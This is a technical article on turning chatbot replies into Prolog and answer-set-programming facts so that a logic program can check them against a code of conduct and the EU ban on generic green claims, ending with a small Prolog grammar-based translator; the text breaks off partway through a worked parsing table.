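# Translating chat into logical facts so that a program can check what a chatbot says

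## How a logic program checks a chatbot's answer

Companies use chatbots to answer customers' questions. One proposal from machine ethics, the study of the ethical behaviour of automated systems, is to check each reply against the company's code of conduct with a logic program, which is a set of facts and rules from which a general-purpose solver derives conclusions. Because a logic program cannot process English, another component must first translate each sentence of the chat into a logical fact, which the solver uses in place of the sentence.

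*A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues, 2021) describes EthicalEvalMAS, a small prototype that carries out the whole process. It consists of six small programs, called agents, that pass messages to one another. One forwards the client's question and another forwards the reply, which may come from a chatbot or a human employee. A text extractor copies the reply out of the chat window and sends it to the translator, which turns it into facts. The checker tests those facts against its rules and returns a verdict, which a monitoring agent reports to whoever wrote the reply.

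The translator is written in Prolog, the best-known logic programming language. The checker runs Clingo, a solver for answer set programming (ASP). ASP is a form of logic programming in which the solver returns sets of facts that together satisfy the program.

### From a sentence to a verdict

In the example that Dyoub and colleagues work through, a client asks "what are the features of ProductX?" and gets the reply "ProductX is environmentally friendly". They count this reply as unethical. In their scenario the product's effect on the environment is irrelevant to the client's request, and the company uses an attractive slogan to manipulate the client into buying. The translator turns the reply into one line:

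```
environmentally_friendly(productX).
```

The name before the brackets is a predicate, a named property or relation that takes a fixed number of arguments. This one takes one argument, while `likes(bob, coffee)` takes two. The argument `productX` is a constant, a fixed name for one particular thing. It starts with a lowercase letter here, though it had a capital in the chat, because Prolog and ASP use initial capitals for variables, which can stand for anything. If the translator had kept the capital, the line would mean in Prolog that everything is environmentally friendly, and Clingo would not run it. A fact is a predicate with its arguments filled in, stated to the program as true.

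The checker already holds some background knowledge about customer service, including this fact:

```
sensitiveSlogan(environmentally_friendly(productX)).
```

Here the translated expression sits inside another predicate. On its own line, it asserted something about the product, but inside the brackets it only names a claim, much as quotation marks let us mention a sentence without asserting it. The line classifies that claim as a sensitive slogan, and the classification doesn't depend on whether the claim is true.

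The checker also holds a rule:

```
unethical(V1) :- sensitiveSlogan(V1), not relevant(V1), answer(V1).
```

In the rule, `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". The variable `V1` stands for the same thing throughout. Something is therefore unethical if it is a sensitive slogan, nothing shows it to be relevant, and it is an answer. The solver substitutes `environmentally_friendly(productX)` for `V1`. It finds the claim among the slogans and no information about its relevance, so it concludes `unethical(environmentally_friendly(productX))`. If someone then adds the fact `relevant(environmentally_friendly(productX))` and runs the solver again, it no longer reaches this conclusion.

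In the sequence Dyoub and colleagues describe, the chatbot's reply goes to the client before the extractor picks it up, so the client may already have read the slogan when the warning arrives. They note that a component of this kind could instead hold a reply back until it passes the check, but the prototype's monitoring agent only sends notifications.

### The step the example leaves out

The last condition of the rule, `answer(V1)`, needs a fact of its own. For the verdict to follow, the program must contain

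```
answer(environmentally_friendly(productX)).
```

and the translator's printed output is only the part inside the outer brackets. Run the example with exactly the lines printed in the paper and the rule does not fire, because nothing in the program is marked as an answer. A longer companion paper, Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues, in *Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues with a MAS*, goes through the same example and does not show the wrapping either. Presumably some part of the code adds it. One line would do.

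The wrapper still matters because it distinguishes what the chatbot said from what is true. `answer(environmentally_friendly(productX))` records that the chatbot gave this answer. The bare fact, `environmentally_friendly(productX)`, states that the product is environmentally friendly, with only the chatbot's word as evidence. The slogan rule doesn't use the bare fact, so the confusion does no harm in this example, but a rule against false claims would fail because the checker would already have accepted the chatbot's claim as true.

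The group's earlier papers had no such gap because their examples used no translator. *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019), where the slogan rule first appears, includes the fact `answer(environmentallyFriendly)` in the input, and this fact names no product. *Logic-based Machine Learning for Transparent Ethical Agents* (Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar shortcut for a claim about slimming, with a whole sentence written as one constant in `answer(productXisHealthyWayToLooseWeight)`. The solver can compare such a constant with other constants, but it cannot identify the product within it.

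### What "not" means

The condition `not relevant(V1)` holds when the program cannot derive that the slogan is relevant, which is weaker than a claim that the slogan is irrelevant. Prolog and ASP treat every `not p` this way, a convention called negation as failure. It rests on the closed-world assumption that whatever a body of information does not contain or imply is false. People read a railway timetable the same way. If it shows no train at 3:15, they conclude that there is none, and the inference is good because the people who make timetables try to list every train.

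It is unclear whether anyone has tried to list every relevant claim about ProductX. Dyoub and colleagues write that the checker, having no information about relevance, will "safely assume by default the irrelevance" of the slogan. But the client in the example asked for the features of ProductX, and being environmentally friendly could well be one of them. The prototype cannot work this out because relevance is a relation between the question and the reply, and its text extractor copies only the reply, so the question never reaches the checker as a fact. The checker finds the slogan irrelevant because nobody has entered a fact to the contrary.

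ASP also allows a stated denial, with a minus sign. `-p` is a fact like any other, and the program has to contain it or derive it. Dyoub and colleagues use both kinds of negation in their 2020 example, in which a chatbot recommends a product as a healthy way to lose weight. Their rule condemns a claim that no verified certificate supports:

```
unethical(A) :- answer(A), claim(A), not verifiedcertificate(A).
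```

They then add a rule that turns missing information into a denial:

```
-verifiedcertificate(A) :- answer(A), not verifiedcertificate(A).
```

Under this rule, if nothing shows that a certificate backs the answer, the program concludes that none does. This is the closed-world assumption stated explicitly for a single predicate, and a programmer can omit it for predicates whose records are incomplete. The rule also helps with explanations, because a derived denial appears in the solver's output as a fact that an explanation can include, whereas a condition that holds by negation as failure doesn't appear there. For the slimming example, the solver outputs four facts about the chatbot's statement: it is a claim, it is an answer, no verified certificate supports it, and it is unethical.

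A rule that Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi wrote by hand in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (2019) shows why the kind of negation matters. The rule makes it unethical to give customers incorrect information, and its condition is `not_correct(V)`. Because of the underscore, this is an ordinary predicate with "not" in its name, and some fact has to establish it before the rule applies. With a space instead of the underscore, the condition would be negation as failure, and the rule would apply to every answer that the program could not show to be correct. For a checker with little stored knowledge, that would be nearly every answer.

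### How the solver settles on an answer set

Under negation as failure, a rule can depend on what the solver cannot derive, which isn't settled until the solver has finished deriving. ASP resolves this by testing candidate sets of facts, using a definition that Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz published in 1988. The test for a candidate set S removes every rule that has a condition `not p` where p is in S, then deletes the `not` conditions from the remaining rules. S is an answer set if exactly S follows from the resulting program.

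This example uses e for `environmentally_friendly(productX)` and assumes that the missing wrapper is in place, so the program contains `sensitiveSlogan(e)`, `answer(e)` and the slogan rule. The first candidate consists of `sensitiveSlogan(e)`, `answer(e)` and `unethical(e)`. Because it does not contain `relevant(e)`, the test keeps the slogan rule but removes its `not` condition. The remaining program produces exactly the candidate, so the candidate is an answer set. The same candidate without `unethical(e)` fails the test, because the stripped rule still produces `unethical(e)`. If `relevant(e)` is added as a fact, every acceptable candidate must contain it, so the test removes the slogan rule. The only answer set then contains the three stated facts, without `unethical(e)`.

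In ASP, adding a premise can invalidate a conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic. This was a main reason Dyoub and colleagues chose ASP. They describe ethical rules as default rules, which hold in general but allow exceptions. For example, the rule "Do not use sensitive slogans" has an exception for slogans that are relevant to the question, and a programmer can record the exception by adding a fact, without changing the rule.

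An ASP program may have several answer sets, or none. It has none when its rules conflict, for instance when it derives both a fact and its stated denial. If the slogan rule is missing, nothing conflicts, and the solver returns an answer set with no verdict in it. Dyoub and colleagues are a little loose about this difference when they describe the prototype. In one place they equate the checker's failure to evaluate a reply with "no answer set", and in another they describe an answer set that contains neither `ethical(...)` nor `unethical(...)`.

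The prototype treats an empty verdict as a reason to ask a person, and starts the learning procedure described below. The 2020 program from Dyoub and colleagues takes a different course, with a rule that makes every answer ethical unless the program derives that it is unethical:

```
ethical(A) :- answer(A), not unethical(A).
```

With this line in place, every reply gets a verdict. But it also makes the checker label a reply ethical when no rule covers its subject. The output is then the same as if the checker had applied a relevant rule and found nothing wrong.

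### Where the slogan rule came from

Dyoub and colleagues obtained the slogan rule in 2019 by inductive logic programming (ILP), a kind of machine learning that outputs logical rules, rather than writing it by hand. An ILP program receives background knowledge B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻. It searches for a set of rules H, called the hypothesis, such that B and H together entail the positive examples but not the negative ones.

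The learner, a program called XHAIL, was given five examples. The slogan about the environment and two placeholders, `xxx` and `yyy`, were labeled unethical, and two more placeholders, `zzz` and `eee`, were labeled not unethical. XHAIL worked in three phases. It first collected the conclusions it had to account for, the three `unethical(...)` facts. For each fact, it then gathered every condition that was true of the example and fitted the mode declarations, a set of templates supplied by a person. This gave three rules, which became identical once variables replaced the names. Finally, it tried to delete as many conditions as it could while still sorting the examples correctly. It kept both conditions, and the whole run took 1.671 seconds on a laptop.

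The printed examples do not quite support the result. All three unethical answers are irrelevant, sensitive slogans, and both acceptable answers are relevant and are not slogans. No example is a relevant slogan, so a shorter rule, under which every sensitive slogan is unethical, would have fitted all five cases equally well. XHAIL is meant to prefer hypotheses with fewer conditions, and it is unclear from the printed derivation why the search kept the relevance condition. Withdrawing the verdict depends on that condition, but the examples give no reason to include it. The condition may well be right, but if so, that is due to the people who set up the problem.

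XHAIL also has to learn again from all examples whenever a new case arrives, and it slows down badly as the examples multiply. The group therefore moved to ILED, which revises its current rule case by case. In the 2020 paper, Dyoub and colleagues trace an ILED run on the slimming claims and similar ones. After one unethical example, the rule was that every answer is unethical, and it stayed the same through the next case. An acceptable answer then made ILED add the condition that no verified certificate exists, and the fifth case made it add the condition that the answer contains a claim.

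In EthicalEvalMAS, learning starts when the checker returns no verdict. According to the companion paper by Dyoub and colleagues, a human expert must supply the labelled example, the background knowledge and the mode declarations. ILED then produces a rule, the checker stores it, and the solver evaluates the same reply again.

### Why use logic at all

A customer-service code asks for honesty, confidentiality or accountability without specifying which replies would violate these principles. Dyoub and colleagues argue that experts cannot write down in advance all the intermediate rules needed to connect the principles to particular cases. For example, they consider it unethical for an employee to tell a customer that a competitor uses substandard materials, even if the statement is true, although the same code requires employees to be truthful. They think it is better for a program to learn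 the intermediate rules from cases that competent people have judged.

Other kinds of machine learning also learn from judged cases, but the group wants logic in particular because it produces rules that a person can read and correct. A manager who disagrees with the slogan rule can point to the condition that is wrong, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network. ILP also needs only a few examples, which is an advantage in ethics, where labelled data are scarce. The five-example run supports this in a sense, but when a learner has few examples, much of its result depends on which predicates and templates people chose for it.

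Each verdict also comes with a justification. Dyoub and colleagues contrast this with training an opaque model and fitting a second model to explain it. The second model only approximates the first, so its explanations may be wrong. An answer set contains the verdict together with the facts behind it, and their interface turns these into a sentence: the answer is unethical because it makes a claim about losing weight and no verified certificate supports the claim. They say this takes no further processing. That is roughly true for a program with one applicable rule, but an answer set does not record which facts led to which conclusion, so with dozens of rules someone would have to reconstruct the link.

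A separate checker also has engineering advantages. Dyoub and colleagues point out that a company can test it independently of the chatbot, update it when the code of conduct changes, and reuse it with other systems. They add that one could prove, by hand or with a theorem prover, that the checker meets its specification, "given certain premises".

Those premises include the translated facts. A proof about the checker shows that the right verdict follows from `environmentally_friendly(productX)`, but it cannot show that this fact correctly translates what the chatbot told the client. The readable rules and the justifications have the same limit, because they explain only how the checker gets from the facts to a verdict. If the translator gets a sentence wrong, the checker will clearly explain its verdict on a claim the chatbot didn't make.

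### How much of this anyone has tested

Dyoub and colleagues report that they tried the prototype on "a very small set of examples", and the companion paper describes the examples as similar to one another. Neither paper gives the number of sentences or the rate of correct verdicts, and neither measures the translator on its own. Dyoub and colleagues attribute the limited testing to the lack of a suitable dataset, and they put a web application online to collect scenarios of unethical customer service. They say the system needs substantial improvement and comprehensive testing before it is ready for the market.

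The translator is the weakest part of the system. It is a simple Prolog parser that handles what Dyoub and colleagues call "a small array of English sentences", using a simple grammar and a small part of the vocabulary of customer service. Both papers list the translator among the system's limitations and leave a more effective one to future work. A successful run on "ProductX is environmentally friendly" shows that the parts work together. But that sentence is very simple, with one subject and one property, so the run doesn't show how the translator would handle an ordinary paragraph from a salesperson.

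The code is public, but it does not seem to have been developed into the promised successor. The *Topic* page on Prolog parsers at Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the EthicalEvalMAS repository as 78.1 KB in size and last changed almost four years ago. The group has continued to work on learned ethical rules. All four builders of the prototype are among the six authors who wrote *Towards practical ethics for AI* (Dyoub, Lisi and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed review article. It suggests that moral norms for machines could emerge from reasoning about particular situations. Its abstract proposes a modular framework for deriving practical ethical rules from experience, illustrated with medical case studies, but does not mention translating chat.

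In *Talk2Prolog*, Fuciarelli, Ferrando and colleagues present a system that converts natural-language sentences into Prolog facts, rules and queries. The system comes from a master's thesis defended in Genoa in March 2026. It serves software agents that reason from explicit beliefs rather than checking a sales chat, but both uses involve the same difficulty of turning a sentence into a fact.

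## Choosing the predicates the check needs

Someone has to choose the predicates before a translator can turn a sentence into a fact. The prototype's predicate `environmentally_friendly` repeats the words of its example sentence. A safer method is to start from the rule of conduct and choose predicates for the facts it depends on, because the check can't apply a rule without those facts, and any fact that no rule uses can't change the verdict.

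### What a real rule requires

A rule in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) closely fits the example. It forbids traders from making a "generic environmental claim" unless they can demonstrate "recognised excellent environmental performance relevant to the claim". "Environmentally friendly" is the first of the directive's twelve examples of generic claims.

EU member states have had to apply the rule through their own national laws since 27 September 2026. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Blacklisted In Brussels* (2026), 21 of the 27 had reported such laws. The rule is also easier to enforce than older law on misleading advertising, according to the article. Regulators normally have to show that a claim was likely to change an average consumer's decision, but they don't for this practice because it is on a blacklist. That also makes the rule easier to program,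 since no translator could determine a claim's effect on the average consumer from a sentence.

The rule applies only to traders who address consumers. If a client writes "I heard that ProductX is environmentally friendly", the words match but nobody has broken the rule, so the program needs a predicate for who is speaking. The law covers anyone who acts in a trader's name or on its behalf, according to Mondaq's *The EU EmpCo Directive*. A retailer that repeats a manufacturer's claim on its own website also becomes responsible for it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *The EU Directive On Empowering Consumers For The Green Transition* (2026). A shop is therefore presumably responsible for what its chatbot writes.

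The facts must also record what the claim is about. The directive separately bans claims about a whole product that are true of only one aspect of it, such as "made with recycled material" when only the packaging is recycled. To check both bans, the program needs facts that distinguish the product from its parts.

Whether a claim is generic depends on more than its wording. The directive defines a written or spoken environmental claim as generic if it is not on a sustainability label and nothing on the same medium specifies it "in clear and prominent terms". "Climate-friendly packaging" is generic, while a statement that all the energy used to make the packaging came from renewable sources is specific. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), a non-binding guide to the directive, advises traders to put the specification next to the claim or in the claim itself. A translator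 that handles one sentence at a time cannot tell whether another sentence specifies the claim. The directive's examples of a medium include an advertising spot and an online selling interface, but not a chat, so whoever writes the rule must decide whether a specification two messages later is close enough.

Finally, the Commission describes three ways to prove excellent performance. The product can carry the EU Ecolabel, carry an officially recognised national or regional ecolabel such as the Nordic Swan, or reach the top level under another EU law, such as class A for energy use. The proof must also match the claim. Class A can support "energy efficient", and the Ecolabel can support "environmentally friendly". But the Ecolabel cannot support "biodegradable" if its criteria for that kind of product don't cover biodegradability.

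### The rule as a program

For a shop whose clients are all consumers, a first version of the ban could look like this:

```
violation(C) :-
    claim(C, Speaker, Product, Property),
    acts_for_trader(Speaker),
    generic(C),
    not proven(Product, Property).

generic(C) :-
    claim(C, Speaker, Product, Property),
    environmental(Property),
    not on_label(C),
    not specified(C).

proven(Product, Property) :-
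    award(Product, Scheme),
    supports(Scheme, Property).
```

`C` is an identifier for the claim, so that other facts can refer to it. Suppose the program receives these three facts:

```
claim(c1, chatbot, productX, environmentally_friendly).
acts_for_trader(chatbot).
environmental(environmentally_friendly).
```

The program derives `generic(c1)` and then `violation(c1)`. If someone adds `award(productX, eu_ecolabel)` and `supports(eu_ecolabel, environmentally_friendly)`, it no longer derives the violation. None of the conditions test whether ProductX really is good for the environment. Negation as failure suits the proof condition well because the law puts the burden of proof on the trader, but the shop's list of awards has to be complete.

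Anyone who encodes the definition of "generic" should work from the law itself. The European Commission's guide quotes it correctly in one answer but has "or" instead of "and" in another. With "or", every written claim outside a label would be generic, however precise it was. In the program, the single rule for `generic` with both `not` conditions would become two rules with one condition each.

The program needs seven predicates as input, and most of them do not come from the sentence:

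| What the check needs | Predicate | Where the fact comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker | `claim`, second argument | The chat log |
| The product and the property | `claim`, third and fourth arguments | The sentence |
| The speaker's role | `acts_for_trader` | The company's records |
| Whether the property is environmental | `environmental` | A word list |
| A label or a nearby specification | `on_label`, `specified` | The rest of the page or chat |
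| The proof | `award`, `supports` | Certificates and their criteria |

For this rule, the translator mainly has to fill two arguments. A programmer who starts from the sentence could easily ask the translator for much more and still have no predicate for the certificate.

### One predicate per phrase or one for all claims

The prototype uses flat predicates, with a separate name for each phrase, as in `environmentally_friendly(productX)`. These facts are short and easy to read, and a simple translator can build them from an adjective and a noun. Each predicate can also have its own arguments, such as an amount and a currency for a price.

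The alternative is one general predicate, `claim(productX, environmentally_friendly)`, which takes the property as an argument. In an ordinary Prolog or ASP rule, a variable can stand for an argument but not for the name of a predicate, so flat predicates would need a separate rule for each of the directive's twelve phrases. With the general predicate, a single rule covers all properties, and a new phrase requires only one more `environmental(...)` fact. The prototype gets part of this benefit by placing the flat expression inside `answer(...)`, where a variable can stand for the whole expression. But its fact `sensitiveSlogan(environmentally_friendly(productX))` classifies the phrase only for ProductX.

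The general form fits this ban better. It works well for claims that pair one product with one property, but it is awkward for sentences that contain a quantity or a comparison.

### Few arguments or many

A solver treats predicates with the same name but different numbers of arguments as different predicates. If a programmer adds the speaker to `claim(Product, Property)`, the old rules no longer match the new facts and fail without an error message. Deciding early which arguments each predicate needs helps avoid this.

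A predicate with more arguments keeps related information together, so a rule can retrieve all of it with one condition. But every fact must then fill every argument, even when the sentence doesn't give a value for it. A common solution is to use a constant such as `unspecified`, but then two products with `unspecified` packaging will match as if they had the same packaging.

A rule can also be wrong because a predicate has too few arguments. In the program above, `supports(Scheme, Property)` needs a third argument for the product group. If someone enters `supports(eu_ecolabel, biodegradable)` because the criteria for one product group include biodegradability, the program will accept a claim that any product with the Ecolabel is biodegradable.

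The philosopher Donald Davidson proposed a way around fixed arguments in 1967, in his work on sentences about actions. One can add details to such a sentence almost without end: who did it, to what, where, when and with what tool. Davidson treated the action as a thing in its own right, an event, and attached the extra details to it as separate statements. He kept the agent and the object together with the verb, and later writers separated these as well. In that later style, "The shop replaced the battery on Monday" becomes:

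```
event(e1, replace).
agent(e1, shop).
object(e1, battery).
time(e1, monday).
```

A rule about who replaced the battery can ignore the `time` fact, and adding a detail such as the place takes only a new fact, so the existing rules still work. However, the translator must output four facts with the same identifier, and if it omits the `agent` fact, the other three still look complete. The method doesn't help with "ProductX is environmentally friendly", which describes no action and has no details.

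### One sentence in three encodings

"ProductX uses 30% less plastic than last year's model" shows the difference better. If the chat took place in 2026, a flat version could be:

```
uses_30_percent_less_plastic(productX).
```

A version with four arguments separates the parts:

```
uses_less(productX, plastic, 30, productX_2025).
```

The last version follows the event method, except that the identifier `k1` stands for a comparison instead of an action:

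```
comparison(k1).
subject(k1, productX).
material(k1, plastic).
reduction(k1, 30).
baseline(k1, productX_2025).
```

The solver sees the flat name as a single unit and cannot find the number 30 or the word "plastic" inside it. The three versions therefore answer different questions:

| Question | Flat predicate | Four arguments | Separate facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this claim concern ProductX? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
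| Does it concern plastic? | Only with an added rule | Yes | Yes |
| Is the reduction at least 20%? | No | Yes | Yes |
| What is the basis of comparison? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is the plastic in the product or the packaging? | No | Only with a fifth argument | With one more fact, if the chat says |

The sentence alone does not settle the last question. A translator should not guess the answer, because it matters for the ban on presenting one aspect as if it were the whole product.

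The best version depends on the rules. For the ban on generic claims, the flat version may be enough, because the program only has to recognise that the claim is specific. The sentence looks specific because it gives a figure and a basis of comparison. If the chatbot writes "ProductX is environmentally friendly" and adds the sentence about plastic straight afterwards, the second sentence may count as the specification of the first, which could then pass the ban. The program would need `specified(c1)` for this.

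Another provision in the directive requires traders who offer a service that compares products on environmental characteristics to tell consumers which products they compared, who supplies them, what method they used, and how they keep the information up to date. It is unclear whether a shop's chatbot offers such a service when it recommends the greener of two kettles. If it does, the checker needs the basis of comparison as a separate item. It also needs a predicate for the method, which none of the three versions has.

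### Recording that someone said it

As bare facts, all three encodings state that ProductX really does use less plastic, so they need a wrapper like the prototype's `answer(...)`. A fuller version also records who spoke, when and how:

```
said(Speaker, Turn, Act, Content)
```

`Turn` is the number of the message in the chat, and `Act` is what the speaker did with the content, such as asserting it or asking about it. An exchange about ProductX could then become:

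```
said(client, 1, ask, has(productX, environmentally_friendly)).
said(chatbot, 2, assert, has(productX, environmentally_friendly)).
```

Both lines have the same content, but only the second can break the ban. As with `answer(...)`, neither line makes the program treat the claim as true. The structure must also represent negation and hedges such as "may be".

One more rule connects the wrapper to the ban:

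```
claim(Turn, Speaker, Product, Property) :-
    said(Speaker, Turn, assert, has(Product, Property)).
```

Here the turn number identifies the claim, which works as long as no message contains two claims. The rules about green claims stay the same. Turn numbers also let a rule require the specification to come in the same message or the next one.

The five separate facts about the comparison do not fit inside the wrapper as easily, because `Content` holds only one term. A programmer can write `said(chatbot, 3, assert, k1)` and leave the five facts outside the wrapper. Those facts then describe what the chatbot claimed, so no rule may treat them as information about the product.

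### One name for each concept

A solver compares names character by character, so it treats `like` and `likes` as unrelated predicates, and does the same with `eco_friendly` and `environmentally_friendly`. If the translator outputs `eco_friendly` and the word list contains only `environmentally_friendly`, the program above reports nothing.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Instruct, Not Answer*, measured how often a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, makes this kind of mistake when it translates logic puzzles into formulas for a theorem prover to solve. The model gave one concept two or more names in 2.8% of its outputs on one set of puzzles, 0.8% on another and 8.2% on a third. The problem is probably worse for a chat checker, because a chat translator must match names that someone else put into the rules, while the puzzle model invented all the names itself and only had to use them consistently.

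Telling the model in its prompt to use one fixed name per concept lowered its accuracy by 1.8 to 4.1 percentage points, depending on the puzzles. Yu and colleagues then gave the instruction to a larger model and trained the small one to imitate it. On the first set of puzzles, with one of the two larger models tried as teachers, this raised a strict score for repeated correct answers by 13 points compared with the same training without the instruction. On the third set, it lowered the score by 15.9 points. Even the gain is hard to credit to better naming, because after the training that produced it, the model used different names for the same concept slightly more often than it had before any training. The clearest improvement was that it wrote fewer formulas the prover could not read.

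A more dependable approach is to choose one canonical name for each concept and map its synonyms to that name, in the translator's dictionary or with a table of facts. Which words count as synonyms depends on the rule. "Eco-friendly" and "environmentally friendly" can share a name because the European Commission accepts the same ecolabels as proof of both. "Energy efficient" is on the same list of generic claims, but it needs its own name because a class A energy rating supports it and does not support "environmentally friendly". "Green" cannot be mapped without checking the context, because it may just be the product's colour.

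### When the vocabulary has no word for it

A fixed list of names prevents the translator from inventing new ones, but the list can turn out to be too short. Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *NEUROSTAR*, when they used language models to translate Virginia's driving laws into temporal logic, a logic for stating what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. Their formulas are built from propositions such as `ego_stopped`, which means that the automated car has stopped. These propositions take no arguments, but they play the same role as predicates.

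Earlier work had selected 114 sections of the driving code as relevant to automated cars and had formalized six by hand. Saha and colleagues took the other 108, averaging 273 words each. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model, read the laws and produce a library of 352 propositions, each described in English. Amazon similarly advises users of its commercial rule checker to describe their variables carefully. Two other models, each run at two settings, then wrote four candidate formulas for every law. The system rejected any formula that used a proposition from outside the library. It found sequences of events for which the candidates gave different results, had a language model judge which of these the law allowed, and sent the answers back for another round of drafting.

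The candidates converged for 107 laws, and one of the resulting formulas was trivially true. For each of the remaining 106, the researchers took one short sequence of events that broke the formula and judged whether it also broke the law. The sequence broke the law in 89 cases (83.9%). A formula has to pass this test to be correct, but it can pass and still be wrong about other situations.

Saha and colleagues report that the main limitation they observed was missing vocabulary. Virginia's law on aggressive driving covers several behaviours, including speeding, following too closely and ignoring lane markings. The system reduced all of them to one proposition, `ego_aggressive_driving`, and a formula under which the car never does it. The logic is hard to fault, but someone else still has to work out what counts as aggressive driving. The library also had no propositions for many distances,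 speeds and named roads, so the formulas often omitted them.

The researchers do not count how many laws the gap affected, and the 83.9% probably includes some of the affected formulas. A sequence in which the car drives aggressively breaks both the formula and the law, so the formula would pass the test. The gap appeared even though the model had read all the laws before it wrote the library. One pass through the rules is evidently not enough, and someone has to extend the library when a formula comes out suspiciously short.

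The same shortcut for green claims would be to output `generic(c1)` directly. The rest of the program would run, but the legal judgement would be made in the translation, and the checker's only explanation for a violation would be that the claim is generic. The directive's list of examples ends with "similar statements", which no word list can fully cover, so someone has to decide whether "kind to the planet" counts as one. It is better to record that decision as `environmental(kind_to_the_planet)`, a single line that a person can read and correct, and let the program derive the rest.

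## Writing a rule-based translator in Prolog

Once someone has chosen the predicates, the translator has to turn sentences into facts that use them. The oldest way to build a translator is to write a grammar by hand, in which each rule matches a sentence pattern and gives the corresponding fact. EthicalEvalMAS has a parser of this kind. A small parser takes only a few lines of Prolog, a language that grew out of an attempt to make a computer answer questions in French.

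### How Prolog grew out of a parser

In *The birth of Prolog* (1992), Colmerauer and Roussel describe how their group in Marseille began in 1971 with a program that reasoned about short French texts. Fifty rules turned the sentences into logical formulas, a theorem prover drew conclusions from the formulas, and 17 more rules turned the conclusions back into French. After a user typed that cats kill mice and that Tom is a cat who does not like mice who eat cheese, the program could list what Tom does.

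Those rules were in an older language. In 1972 Alain Colmerauer worked out how to write the grammar in logic as well, and the group built a new question-answering program in Prolog, which they were designing at the same time. The program was the first large one written in Prolog, with 610 facts and rules. Colmerauer wrote 334 of them, mostly to analyse sentences. One text they gave the program stated that every psychiatrist is a person, that every person he analyses is sick, and that Jacques is a psychiatrist in Marseille. When the user asked whether Jacques is sick, the program replied that it didn't know, whereas under negation as failure it would have replied no. Users also had to type an asterisk before every proper name so that the program could recognise it.

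Colmerauer later gave his grammar rules a notation of their own. David Warren and Fernando Pereira simplified it and named the result definite clause grammar (DCG). *Definite Clause Grammars for Language Analysis* (Pereira and Warren, 1980) lists three things a DCG adds to an ordinary grammar. It can build a logical term while it parses the sentence. It can carry information from one part of the sentence to another, such as whether the subject is singular. And it can include ordinary Prolog conditions, such as requiring the day in a date to be a number from 1 to 31.

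### A translator in 23 lines

The following program is for SWI-Prolog, a free Prolog system. It translates sentences of the form "X is Y", sentences with a subject, a verb and an object, and the negations of both.

```
sentence(Fact) --> noun_phrase(X), verb_phrase(X, Fact).

noun_phrase(X) --> entry(name, X).
noun_phrase(X) --> [the], entry(name, X).

verb_phrase(X, Fact)  --> [is], entry(adjective(X), Fact).
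verb_phrase(X, -Fact) --> [is, not], entry(adjective(X), Fact).
verb_phrase(X, Fact)  --> entry(verb(X, Y), Fact), noun_phrase(Y).
verb_phrase(X, -Fact) --> [does, not], entry(base(X, Y), Fact), noun_phrase(Y).

entry(Class, Meaning) --> {lex(Class, Words, Meaning)}, Words.

lex(name, [productx], productX).
lex(name, [box], box).
lex(name, [plastic], plastic).
lex(adjective(X), [environmentally, friendly], environmentally_friendly(X)).
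lex(adjective(X), [recyclable], recyclable(X)).
lex(verb(X, Y), [contains], contains(X, Y)).
lex(base(X, Y), [contain], contains(X, Y)).

words(Text, Words) :-
    string_lower(Text, Lower),
    split_string(Lower, " ", ".!", Parts),
    maplist(atom_string, Words, Parts).

translate(Text) :-
    words(Text, Words),
    phrase(sentence(Fact), Words),
    format("~q.~n", [Fact]).
```

Translation starts with `words`, which puts the text in lower case, splits it at the spaces, and strips full stops and exclamation marks. "ProductX is environmentally friendly." becomes the list `[productx, is, environmentally, friendly]`. The program keeps question marks so that it doesn't record a question as a claim. If a client types "ProductX is environmentally friendly?", the last word is `friendly?`, which no entry matches.

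The `lex` lines are the lexicon. Each gives a word class, the word or words, and the meaning. Pereira and Warren also recommend keeping the dictionary apart from the grammar, with one general rule for each class of words instead of a grammar rule for every word. A new word then takes one line, and so does a synonym:

```
lex(adjective(X), ['eco-friendly'], environmentally_friendly(X)).
```

With this entry, "eco-friendly" and "environmentally friendly" produce the same canonical name.

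The lines with `-->` are the grammar. The arrow means "can consist of", square brackets contain words that must appear literally, and curly brackets contain ordinary Prolog. So the first line means that a sentence can consist of a noun phrase that names some X, followed by a verb phrase that gives a fact about the same X.

Prolog builds the fact during the parse by filling in variables. In "ProductX contains plastic", the entry for "contains" yields `contains(productX, Y)` before Prolog has read the object, and the next noun phrase sets `Y` to `plastic`. The order of the arguments can differ from the order of the words. A small grammar by Pereira and Warren turns "May follows April" into `before(april, may)` because its entry for "follows" puts the object first. Its entry for "precedes" keeps the word order, so both verbs use the predicate `before`.

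The translator uses a minus sign for a negated sentence, which is ASP's notation for explicit negation. For example, "ProductX is not recyclable" becomes `-recyclable(productX)`. Negation as failure would be wrong here because it would express only the lack of a positive claim, and the chatbot has made a negative one.

Finally, `translate` prints the fact followed by a full stop. To get the fuller form that records the speaker, a programmer can change the lexicon entry to give `has(X, environmentally_friendly)` and make the last line wrap that in `said(chatbot, 2, assert, ...)`, without changing the grammar.

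### The example sentence, step by step

SWI-Prolog converts each grammar rule into an ordinary rule with two extra arguments, which hold the words still unread before the phrase and after it. The first line becomes, in effect:

```
sentence(Fact, S0, S) :-
    noun_phrase(X, S0, S1),
    verb_phrase(X, Fact, S1, S).
```

`S0` is the whole list of words, `S1` is what remains after the noun phrase, and `S` is what remains at the end. Colmerauer found this encoding in 1972. It turns parsing into proof, because a list of words is a sentence if Prolog can prove `sentence` with no words left over. The proof for the example goes as follows.

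| Rule or entry that Prolog uses | Words left | What it now knows |
|---|---|---|
| `sentence` | productx is environmentally friendly | It needs a noun phrase, then a verb phrase |
| First `noun_phrase` rule, entry for `[productx]` | is environmentally friendly | `X` is `productX` |
| First `verb_phrase` rule | environmentally friendly | The word "is" matches, and an adjective must follow |
| Entry for `[environmentally, friendly]` | none | `Fact` is `environmentally_friendly(productX)` |

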